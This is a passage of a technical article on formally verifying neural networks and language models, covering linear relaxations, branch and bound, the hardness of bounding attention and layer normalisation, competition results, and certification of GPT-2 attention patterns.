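The gap was small for networks trained to be easy to verify. At the same perturbation size, the relaxation left 17.2% of images uncertified for one such network, while the exact figure was 14.5%. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, so we should expect the wider gap for them.

The barrier can be avoided by bounding a neuron in terms of the separate quantities that feed into it. CROWN's upper line for the second neuron depends only on the sum z₂ = 1 + u + v. Consider this bound instead:

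a₂ ≤ 1.2 + u + (5/7)v

With e = 0.7, the right-hand side is 2.4, 1.4, 1 and 0 at the four corners of the square, and the true values of a₂ are 2.4, 1, 1 and 0. Because ReLU is convex, a linear function that is at least a₂ at the corners is at least a₂ everywhere inside. Combining this bound with a₁ ≥ z₁ gives m ≥ 1.3 − (12/7)v. The minimum of the right-hand side is exactly 0.1, which proves the claim that the triangle could not. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind and shows that they overcome the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The number of these inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier has to select the useful ones.

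Other methods relax several neurons jointly, which is slower. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared several approaches on 1,000 digit images. For one convolutional network, CROWN certified 15.8% of the images, and PRIMA, a strong multi-neuron method, certified 59.8%. An attack failed on 73.2% of the images, so no sound method could have certified more. The paper's own method certified 72.7% by relaxing one neuron at a time and splitting the problem into cases.

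### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one with an unstable neuron on and one with it off, because the neuron is simple once its state is fixed. The verifier bounds each case and splits any undecided case again. If every case has a positive lower bound, the claim holds for the whole intervention set.

At e = 0.7, splitting the second neuron is enough:

- If z₂ ≥ 0, then a₂ = z₂. Since a₁ ≥ z₁, the margin is at least z₁ − z₂ + 1.5 = 1.5 − 2v, which is never below 0.1.
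- If z₂ < 0, then a₂ = 0. Since a₁ ≥ 0, the margin is at least 1.5.

Every intervention falls into one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.1, which is the true minimum. One split is enough to prove the claim. The same two lines of arithmetic work for every e below 0.75.

If we had split the first neuron, the bound for the case z₁ ≥ 0 would still be −0.043, because the second neuron's upper line makes it loose. Verifiers therefore choose carefully which neuron to split. One common rule uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. A refinement tries the most promising splits and keeps the best one. On one photograph classifier that Wang and colleagues tested, the refinement reduced the average number of cases from 205 to 41.

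Splitting also creates information that plain CROWN cannot use. Take the case z₁ ≥ 0 again. The first neuron is now linear, with a₁ = z₁, and the linear bound is

m ≥ z₁ − (6/7)(z₂ + 0.4) + 1.5

Over the square its minimum is −0.1, at u = −0.7 and v = 0.7. But there z₁ = −0.4, so this point does not belong to the case at all. β-CROWN, the method in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects this with a multiplier β for each split. Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting β · z₁ for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the new formula is still a valid lower bound:

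m ≥ (1 − β)z₁ − (6/7)(z₂ + 0.4) + 1.5

With β = 1/7, its minimum over the square rises from −0.1 to −0.043. In the opposite case, z₁ < 0, a multiplier raises the bound from −0.9 to −0.043. The verifier adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every permitted value gives a sound bound. The full tool is called α,β-CROWN after these two sets of numbers, the slopes (usually written α, but s here) and the multipliers β.

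Some cases contain no interventions. Both neurons can be off only if u − v and u + v are both below −1, which would require u < −1. Plain linear bounds do not detect this. Xu and colleagues proved that a verifier that combines these bounds with splitting is therefore incomplete, because an empty case can keep a negative bound even after every neuron has been split. They used a linear program to find such cases. Adding multipliers also reveals that this case is empty. If both splits have the same multiplier β, the bound is 1.5 + 0.6β, which grows without limit as β increases, and this is possible only if the case contains no interventions. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is both sound and complete for ReLU networks.

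Most of the practical gain comes from speed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how, once the multipliers replace linear programs, a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel as large matrix multiplications. On the hardest of three photograph classifiers, a verifier based on linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per claim, took 39 minutes on average and ran out of time on 36% of the claims. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases in two minutes and ran out of time on 3%.

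A verifier can also split the range of an input. At e = 0.7, the linear bound depends most strongly on v, so we divide the square at v = 0. For v ≥ 0, the second neuron is always on and the bound is 0.1. For v ≤ 0, the first neuron is always on and the bound is about 1.2. These bounds also prove the claim. Input splitting suits an intervention set with few free numbers, such as a single steering direction or a small subspace. A ball at one token of GPT-2-XL has too many coordinates for this, so splitting neurons is the better option.

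α,β-CROWN usually looks for a counterexample first. It follows the gradient of the margin downhill and moves any point that leaves the intervention set back to the edge. At e = 1 this succeeds immediately. Near the starting point the margin is 1.5 − 2v, so the search increases v to its limit, reaching u = 0, v = 1. There z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, so the margin is 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which refutes the claim. The tool computes a linear bound only if the search fails, and it starts splitting only if that bound is not positive.

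The table lists each method's lower bound at three intervention sizes and the largest radius at which the method certifies the claim. For larger networks, researchers find this radius by repeatedly halving the interval between a size the method can certify and one it cannot.

| Method | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 | e = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.375 |
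| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.667 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.5 | −0.043 | −0.75 | 0.683 |
| Zonotope | 0.5 | −0.043 | −0.75 | 0.683 |
| One split on the second neuron | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The completeness proof relies on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. If a verifier splits the range of a smooth function such as GELU, each piece is still curved, so the bounding lines fit more closely after every split but never become exact.

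### Exact methods

The oldest complete verifiers pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Here, those conditions are the limits on u and v, the equations of the network, and m ≤ 0. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that no solution exists proves the guarantee.

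A naive solver would try both states of every neuron, up to 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones these choices by extending the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programs. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one by one, and tries the neuron's two states separately only if repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Even at this size, finding the smallest harmful change to a single input could take several hours.

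Mixed-integer programming describes the same problem with a switch for each neuron. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For the second neuron at e = 0.7, with a helper variable t and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1, the conditions are

a₂ − t = z₂, with a₂ ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0

a₂ ≤ 2.4(1 − δ) and t ≤ 0.4δ

If δ = 0, then t must be zero and a₂ = z₂, so the neuron is on. If δ = 1, then a₂ must be zero, so the neuron is off. The constants 2.4 and 0.4 come from the neuron's range, so these solvers also need bounds before they start. If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions reduce to a₂ ≤ (6/7)(z₂ + 0.4), which is the upper side of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver typically starts from this relaxation and then fixes the switches one at a time, so it also does branch and bound. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer solving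 for some smaller networks.

### Why no exact method is fast in every case

Katz and colleagues also showed that the underlying question is NP-complete. Given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the question is whether some permitted input produces a permitted output. They translated 3-SAT into it, a logic problem that asks whether a list of clauses, each with three options, can all be true together. Each logical variable becomes an input of 0 or 1, and each clause becomes one neuron:

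y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, y is 1 if at least one of the three options is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of y, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

Sälzer and Lange repaired two gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. First, the proof used a check meant to force each input between 0 and 1 close to one of the two ends, but an input of 0.5 passes it. Second, the proof didn't rule out that a counterexample might need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange showed that if there is a counterexample, there is always a short one, because fixing which neurons are on leaves a linear program, and linear programs have short solutions. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard with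 a single hidden layer and a single output, so an intervention just before the last block of a network can still be hard to rule out.

A counterexample can always be short, but no known type of proof for negative guarantees is short for every network. The record of a branch-and-bound run is a proof, but it may list exponentially many cases.

The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and a particular network can be much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Stable ReLUs don't count towards that limit because they are already linear. In the example, neither neuron needs a split until e exceeds 0.5. In a larger network, too, more neurons become unstable as the intervention set grows, and each can double the number of cases.

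## Why are attention and layer normalisation hard to bound?

A ReLU has a single input, so a verifier can enclose it between two lines. Attention multiplies two quantities, both of which an intervention may change, and layer normalisation divides a vector by a number computed from that same vector. Bounds on these operations are loose mainly because a verifier that bounds them one at a time ignores how their inputs depend on each other.

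An attention head works in three steps. It multiplies the current token's normalised vector by a matrix to get a query q, and multiplies the vector of each token it can see by two other matrices to get a key k and a value v. Then

score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √n, where n is the length of the list q

weight: aⱼ = e^sⱼ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

An intervention on the current token changes the query, one of the keys and one of the values at the same time, because the token also attends to itself.

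### One head worked by hand

Take a head that sees two tokens, the current one and an earlier one, and let a single number u between −1 and 1 describe the intervention. Suppose it turns the current token's query into 2 + u and its key into 2 − u. Leaving out the division by √n, the current token's score with itself is

s₁ = (2 + u)(2 − u) = 4 − u²

which lies between 3 and 4. Suppose also that the earlier token's key responds only to a part of the query that u leaves alone, so that its score stays at 4.

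Intervals put the query and the key between 1 and 3 and their product between 1 and 9. Shi and colleagues use planes instead. If x lies between l and L, and y between p and P, then (x − l)(y − p) and (x − l)(P − y) cannot be negative. Multiplying these out gives

xy ≥ px + ly − lp

xy ≤ Px + ly − lP

In the example, the lower plane is x + y − 1 = 3, which gives an exact lower bound. The upper plane is 3x + y − 3 = 5 + 2u, which rises to 7, although the score never exceeds 4. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), each score is a sum of 64 such products, and each product needs its own planes.

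The softmax comes next. With two tokens, the current token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(4 − s₁)). If s₁ can be anywhere between 3 and 7, this weight is between 0.27 and 0.95, and the earlier token's weight is between 0.05 and 0.73. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges allows both weights to be at their upper limits together, where they sum to 1.68. If both tokens had the value 10, the head would always output exactly 10, but the verifier's upper bound would be 16.8. Computing the softmax by dividing one interval by another gives an even looser bound. The exponential of s₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and treating the two occurrences as independent would allow a single weight of 14.7.

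The last step loses a third link, the one between a token's weight and its value. Let the earlier token's value be 10 and the current token's value be 10 + 4u. The current token's value is highest at u = 1, where it is 14 and its weight is 0.27. Its weight is highest at u = 0, where the weight is 0.5 and the value is 10. The true output is 10 + 4u/(1 + e^(u²)), which peaks at about 11.1. A verifier that combines the largest weight with the largest value gets a bound of 12, even if it uses the exact range of each weight and makes the weights sum to one.

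| How the bound treats the head | Highest score allowed | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| One upper plane per product, weights bounded separately | 7 | 20.6 |
| Average of two upper planes, weights bounded separately | 5 | 17.5 |
| Average of two upper planes, weights sum to one | 5 | 12.9 |
| Exact score range, weights sum to one | 4 | 12.0 |
| True maximum | 4 | 11.1 |

The table combines ranges after the first step. Actual verifiers usually also carry linear formulas through the softmax and weighted sum, which keeps some of the links that the table drops.

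### Methods that restore some of the links

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into an exponential, a sum and a division, and bounded each with lines or planes. They did not require the weights to sum to one. According to *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023), Bonaert and colleagues added this requirement in a zonotope method published in 2021. They also wrote each weight in the form 1/(1 + e^(4 − s₁)) used above, which avoids dividing two related quantities.

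Wei and colleagues replaced some of the linear bounds with curved ones. The logarithm of an attention weight is a concave function of the scores, so it can serve as its own upper bound. A verifier then needs a linear approximation only to convert the logarithm back into a weight. They proved that the resulting upper bound is never looser than the earlier linear one. In their numerical tests, it had about half the average error of a second curved bound, which was much tighter than the linear bound. A tool that uses the curved bounds directly needs a convex optimisation solver because they are not linear.

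The second row of the table comes from a newer refinement. Each product has two valid upper planes, one touching the surface along each pair of adjacent edges of the square. In the example they are 5 + 2u and 5 − 2u. Each rises to 7, but their average is 5 everywhere. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that choosing how to mix the two planes is the same problem as choosing the slope of the lower line under a ReLU. The smaller of two planes A and B equals A − max(0, A − B), and replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α gives the mixture (1 − α)A + αB. Gradient methods can then adjust α separately for each product, as they do for ReLU slopes.

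They tested this on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers. At six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with Shi and colleagues' planes, while at one layer there was little difference. The optimisation took 34 to 97 times as long. For one six-layer model, it took 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds. A faster variant, which picks one of the two planes by a simple rule, took at most 1.7 times as long as the original method. It increased the radius by a factor of up to 1.8, but sometimes made it smaller. In the example above, this variant would still give 7, because neither plane alone does better.

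### Dividing by the standard deviation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, which is a linear step, and then divides by their standard deviation σ. A verifier needs a good lower bound on σ to keep its bounds on the result from becoming too large. Shi and colleagues bounded the square of each centred entry from below by a line that is never negative, because a negative variance has no square root. When a centred entry's range includes zero, the only such line is the constant zero.

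Suppose a vector has 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, half of them 1 and half −1. Its mean is 0, its standard deviation is 1 and its length is √768, or about 27.7. An intervention slightly longer than 1 can bring any single entry to zero. If the verifier bounds each entry separately, every entry's range includes zero, so its lower bound on the variance is zero. But bringing even two entries to zero at once would take an intervention of length 1.41. An intervention slightly longer than 1 can shorten the whole vector by only about 1, so the true standard deviation never falls below about 0.96. The verifier still has to allow for layer normalisation dividing by almost zero, and its bound is finite only because the model adds a small constant to the variance.

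In a one-layer sentiment classifier trained by Shi and colleagues, the average certified radius was 0.019 with standard layer normalisation and 0.483 without the division by σ. Accuracy changed only from 91.7% to 91.5%. The two radii are not on the same scale, because the closest word substitution that changed the prediction was about 15 times further away in the standard model. As a share of that distance, the certified radius was 0.13% with the division and 48% without it. Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division from the models in their main experiments, and Liu and colleagues did the same. Someone training a new model can do this too, but a guarantee about steering an existing language model has to include the division.

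### The query makes the problem hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that the softmax is not what makes the worst case hard to compute, even though its exponentials and division make it look like the most complicated of the three steps. The problem is to find the largest output of one head in a chosen direction when the head's weights are fixed and each token's normalised vector can vary within its own set. The output in that direction can represent the head's direct contribution to a margin, provided the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed.

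If the scores can vary freely within given ranges and the values are fixed, raising a token's score raises the output when the token's value is above the current output and lowers it when the value is below. The output is therefore largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. A program can find this maximum by sorting the n tokens by value and trying the n + 1 possible places to divide the list.

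The problem is also tractable if the tokens vary but the query is fixed. Let hⱼ be token j's value in the chosen direction. The output is a ratio of two sums, and it exceeds a number λ exactly when

e^s₁ (h₁ − λ) + e^s₂ (h₂ − λ) + … > 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. The program can maximise every term separately and then search for the λ at which the maxima add up to zero. That λ is the exact worst case, and the maximising tokens are an intervention that achieves it. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds. The method works only if the intervention changes earlier tokens and leaves the current one fixed, and only in the first attention layer after the intervention. By the next layer, attention has carried information from the altered tokens into the current one, so its query varies too.

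When the query and a key both vary, the score contains a product of two unknown vectors, and bounding attention is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei's proof restricts the vectors to a box, where the largest score occurs at a corner, and choosing a corner means choosing a sign for every entry. With suitable weights, finding the best corner is equivalent to maximum cut, a well-known NP-hard problem that involves dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

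Even approximate bounds are hard to compute. If the score between the two tokens can range over an interval of length 1.12 to 2, no fast algorithm can always approximate the bound to within 1/200 of the distance between the highest and lowest outputs, unless P = NP. These results are for boxes and have not been extended to balls, which are the more natural choice for steering vectors. The two-token construction becomes easy if balls centred on zero replace the boxes, and the paper leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more tokens.

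### Bounding a whole head at once

For a varying query, Ataei bounds the head with a single optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the changes to the tokens, the attention weights, and an extra variable for the product of each pair of these. The extra variables make both the scores and the output linear. The method arranges the extra variables in a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, which ties them to the products they stand for. Genuine products always satisfy this condition, and standard solvers can handle it. The weights must sum to one, and each must lie between the exponential of its logarithm and a chord above the exponential curve.

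Three kinds of error remain, and each shrinks with the square of the radius ρ:

- The chord lies above the exponential by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight, where w is the width of the range of the weight's logarithm. This width is roughly proportional to ρ.
- The variable for a product of a query change and a key change can be wrong by an amount proportional to ρ × ρ.
- The same is true of the product of a change in weight and a change in value.

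Halving the radius therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, while the output's movement only halves. If a method bounds weights and values separately, as in the fourth row of the first table, its error can stay the same fraction of the movement however small the radius is. Ataei also constructed a head for which the joint method's error is proportional to ρ², so a better analysis could not improve that rate.

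Ataei then tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five prompts. Each token could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of its norm after normalisation. The table gives results for the fifth token of each prompt when all five tokens vary. Each error is the median over 720 cases, expressed as a share of the distance between the highest and lowest outputs. No exact solution was available here, so the error is measured from the worst intervention a search found.

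| Radius, as a share of each token's norm | CROWN's error | Ataei's error | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 7.8 |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 4.8% | 11.8 |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% | 22.2 |

With a fixed query, the exact worst case was available for comparison, and CROWN's error was 4.4 to 4.7 times the certificate's. The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases across the two settings. Its advantage was a smaller error rather than a better rate, since CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, or slightly faster. However, CROWN was much faster to run, taking 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, compared with a median of 22 seconds for the certificate with a varying query. The certificate took over six minutes for the thirteenth token of a prompt.

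All of these radii are small. The theory predicts high accuracy as long as the logarithm of each attention weight stays within a range of about 1, and in GPT-2 small a change of about 0.4% of a token's norm is enough to exceed that range. At 1%, 94% of the cases were in a region where several tokens compete for attention and where every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads. Splitting the range of the scores into cases, with 24 solver runs per head, reduced the median error at the 1% radius from 8.7% to 2.0% on one prompt. However, the gentlest steering that Aparin and Gaintseva tested needs a vector about 10% as long as the activation. The comparison is rough, because they measured activations before normalisation and Ataei perturbed them afterwards, but 10% is more than twenty times 0.4%.

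### A sum of maxima in place of one joint maximum

CROWN with optimised slopes did only slightly better than plain CROWN on these heads. Running the optimisation for 500 steps instead of 20 changed the median comparison with the certificate by less than 0.1%. Ataei traces this to a limit shared by every method that encloses each operation separately with linear bounds.

Any straight line that lies above x² for all x between −ω and ω is at least ω² at both ends, so it is also at least ω² at x = 0, where the curve is zero. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many such squares, each with its own x and ω, and every x depends on the same intervention d. At d = 0 every x is zero, so the lines add up to at least the sum of all the ω², and no bound built from them can be lower than this. The true maximum can be far smaller, because one intervention usually cannot push every x to the end of its range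 at once.

The same argument applies to products. On the square where x and y run from 1 to 3, any plane above xy must be at least (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/2 = 5 at the centre. The averaged plane in the worked example was therefore the best possible, although the true score never exceeds 4.

The variance in layer normalisation is an extreme case. An intervention of length ρ changes the d centred entries of a vector by amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, and this adds two things to the variance: a part that is linear in the changes, and the average of their squares. No single entry can change by more than ρ√(1 − 1/d), slightly less than ρ because the mean moves too. Hence

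separate bounds: average of the squares ≤ ρ²(1 − 1/d) = ρ²(d − 1)/d

joint bound: c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ ρ², so average of the squares ≤ ρ²/d

The ratio is d − 1, which is 767 for GPT-2 small. For the earlier vector of ones and minus ones, an intervention of length 1 can raise the variance from 1 to about 1.07, but using a separate upper line for each entry gives an upper bound of at least 2. Better slopes cannot fix this. To tighten the bound, a verifier has to treat the entries jointly or split the intervention set into smaller pieces.

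The factor of 767 applies to this one term, and Ataei derived it mathematically. To see how much such losses matter in a trained model, the paper perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and subtracted the linear part of the block's response. It then used CROWN to bound the effect of the remainder on a head in the next block. Over 132 cases, the bounds predicted by the argument were 33 to 722 times too large, with a median of 140. For radii up to 0.1% of the token's norm, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times larger than predicted. Most of the predicted excess (79 to 92%) came from the activation function in the feed-forward block and from the products of attention weights and values, so layer normalisation was not the main cause at these radii. A bound on the block's full response, which includes the linear part, is loose by a smaller factor.

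### What controlled tokens cannot make a layer output

The bounds so far cover small changes around an actual activation. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed reachable sets from control theory to cover much larger changes. They let k tokens have any vectors of length up to M, kept the other m tokens fixed, and asked which outputs a self-attention layer cannot produce at one of the fixed tokens.

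Let y be the output at that token when the controlled tokens are absent, and let g be the sum of e^s over its scores with the fixed tokens. The controlled tokens add some amount D to the denominator of the softmax. D is at most k·e^α, where α is the highest score that the vectors' lengths and the weight matrices permit. What the token reads from the fixed tokens then shrinks to

g/(g + D) × y

but still points in the same direction. What it reads from the controlled tokens has a length of at most

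D/(g + D) × σM

where σ here is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. To produce a given target output exactly, the second part must cancel any component of the first part that is at right angles to the target. Let b be the length of that component of y. The common denominator drops out, and the target is unreachable whenever

g × b > k·e^α × σM

This negative guarantee covers large interventions and is simple to calculate, but it is weak. Since y is a weighted average of the fixed tokens' values, b is at most σM if the fixed vectors have length at most M. The condition can then hold only if g exceeds k·e^α. Each fixed token contributes at most e^α to g, so the theorem excludes nothing once there are as many controlled tokens as fixed ones. With one controlled token and 19 fixed tokens whose scores are close to zero, α would have to be below about 2.9. In GPT-2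 small, Ataei's bounds allowed the logarithm of an attention weight to vary over an interval about 2.65 wide when tokens moved by only 1% of their norm, so α for vectors of full length is probably much higher.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts that made a chosen token the most likely next token, but they did not use the theorem to rule out outputs of complete models. With at most ten added tokens, they succeeded for the correct next word of Wikipedia passages in at least 97% of cases. For targets drawn from the full range from most to least likely, they succeeded in 46% of cases on the model Falcon-7b. The search did not establish whether the remaining targets were unreachable.

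Even where the theorem applies, it excludes only one exact output vector, and many vectors can lead to the same next token. Ataei's method for a fixed query is better suited to a guarantee about a margin, because it gives the exact limit of the layer's output in any chosen direction, one head at a time. It covers the same setting, since the query comes from a token that nobody controls.

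## How large a model can be verified today?

Ataei's certificate handles one attention head at a time. For whole networks, the best evidence comes from the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. Researchers submit benchmarks, which are sets of networks with claims to prove or refute, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues report the 2025 results for seven tools and 25 benchmarks. Teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. Each claim had its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours.

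The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,567 of 1,600 possible points on the 16 main benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228) and CORA (987). It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 claims (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. However, 1,080 of the claims were about networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021.

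It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner and colleagues list a newcomer, Vibecheck, second and PyRAT third. The networks had not grown since 2025. The largest was still VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the vision transformer benchmark still consisted of two models with at most 76,000 parameters.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The table shows how much α,β-CROWN settled on seven of the 2025 benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

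| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Claims | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
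| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 100% |

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every claim about VGG16 and left three-eighths of those about the transformers undecided. The benchmark's designers had already made the transformers easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and training them to resist attacks. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training multiplies and shifts each entry by fixed numbers, so a verifier doesn't have to bound a division. VGG16 has no attention, only convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling.

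However, this comparison does not control for image selection or time limits. The transformer benchmark excluded every image on which an attack succeeded or a simple linear bound gave a proof. The 62.5% is therefore a share of the hard cases, and the share over all images could be quite different. Tools had 100 seconds for each claim about a transformer, while the 18 claims about VGG16 could share six hours, an average of 20 minutes each.

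The image generators better show how the intervention set affects what can be verified. Each network turns five numbers (a distance and four noise values) into a picture of a vehicle, then estimates the distance from that picture. Each claim is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance when the five numbers vary within small ranges. Three tools settled all 21 claims, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters and some are vision transformers. With five inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges into small pieces, which is impractical with 3,072 inputs.

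But the number of inputs doesn't determine what can be verified either. α,β-CROWN settled more claims on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although Tiny ImageNet has three times as many inputs and the networks were similar in size. The radius can matter more. In a benchmark on camera movement, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 claims, which cover camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre or similarly tiny rotations.

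Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs are unstable, meaning that they can switch between on and off within the input set. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, none with more than 625,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the claims and the next best tool settled 35%. Training also affects the number of unstable ReLUs, which is one reason the networks that Salman and colleagues took from verification-friendly training were so much easier to certify.

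In 2025, only one benchmark started from text. A separate language model turned sentences into vectors, which were reduced to 30 numbers each and used to train a small classifier, for example one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the claim to check was that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box around the vectors of that sentence's paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims. But each proof covers only the classifier, which has a single hidden layer, and not the language model that produced the vectors.

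### Polynomial zonotopes on GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) applied set-based verification to pretrained language models, including GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). Their intervention set is a box in which every entry of each token's vector entering the first layer may change by up to a radius ε. For eight tokens in GPT-2 small, 6,144 numbers can vary. At ε = 0.001, each token's vector in that model can move a Euclidean distance of at most 0.028. They report that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

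A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope whose noise terms may also be multiplied together, so the product of a query and a key stays exact. The head in the previous section had a query of 2 + u and a key of 2 − u. The best plane allowed its score to reach 5, whereas the polynomial 4 − u² gives the true maximum of 4.

Zhang and colleagues mostly certify attention patterns. Their main claim is that the token with the highest attention weight stays the same throughout the box. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that no other token's score overtakes the leader's. The difference between the two scores is a quadratic in the noise terms t₁, t₂, …:

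p(t) = c + Σ aₖtₖ + Σ Hₖₖtₖ² + 2 Σ Hₖₗtₖtₗ, where the last sum runs over pairs k < l

Each tₖ lies between −1 and 1 and each tₖ² between 0 and 1, so p can never exceed

c + Σ |aₖ| + Σ max(0, Hₖₖ) + 2 Σ |Hₖₗ|

If this number is negative for every other token, the leading token stays in first place. Layer normalisation, which comes before attention in GPT-2, isn't a polynomial, so the bound must also include the error from approximating it. The other two claims are that a chosen token keeps at least a stated share of the attention, and that the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, stays within limits.

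None of these is a claim about the model's output, because a head can keep attending to the same token while the information it copies from there changes. The results do bear on interpretability. Earlier researchers had labelled two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's top attention target on all 60 prompts they tested, but the other's on only one. This suggests that the second head is more fragile, though failing to certify a target does not prove that a perturbation within that radius can change it.

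A separate experiment covered all twelve layers of GPT-2 small and tested whether the most likely next token stays the same. This is the study's closest result to the negative guarantee defined at the start. The table compares the certified shares with the shares for which an attack found no violation. No sound method can certify more than the latter.

| Claim | Radius | Certified | No violation found | Error term |
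|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top attention target, GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | formulas |
| Same, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | sampled |
| Same, third layer (one prompt) | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | sampled |
| Same, GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | sampled |
| Same, GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | sampled |
| Next token, GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | sampled |
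| Next token, GPT-2 small | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | sampled |

At a radius of 0.001, linear bounds in the style of CROWN certified 43.5% of the first-layer claims but only 0.2% of the second-layer claims. Polynomial zonotopes do better, but the share they certify falls quickly as the radius grows. In the first layer, it fell from 70.2% at a radius of 0.001 to 9.6% at 0.005.

The calculation took about 5 seconds per prompt for the first layer of GPT-2 small. For the second layer, the paper's summary gives 22 seconds, but its appendix gives 130 seconds for the derivatives and 90 for the rest. GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per prompt, and the calculation covered only the first of its 24 layers and the attention pattern of the second. The model's total of 355 million parameters therefore greatly overstates the size of what was bounded.

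### Which of these results are proofs?

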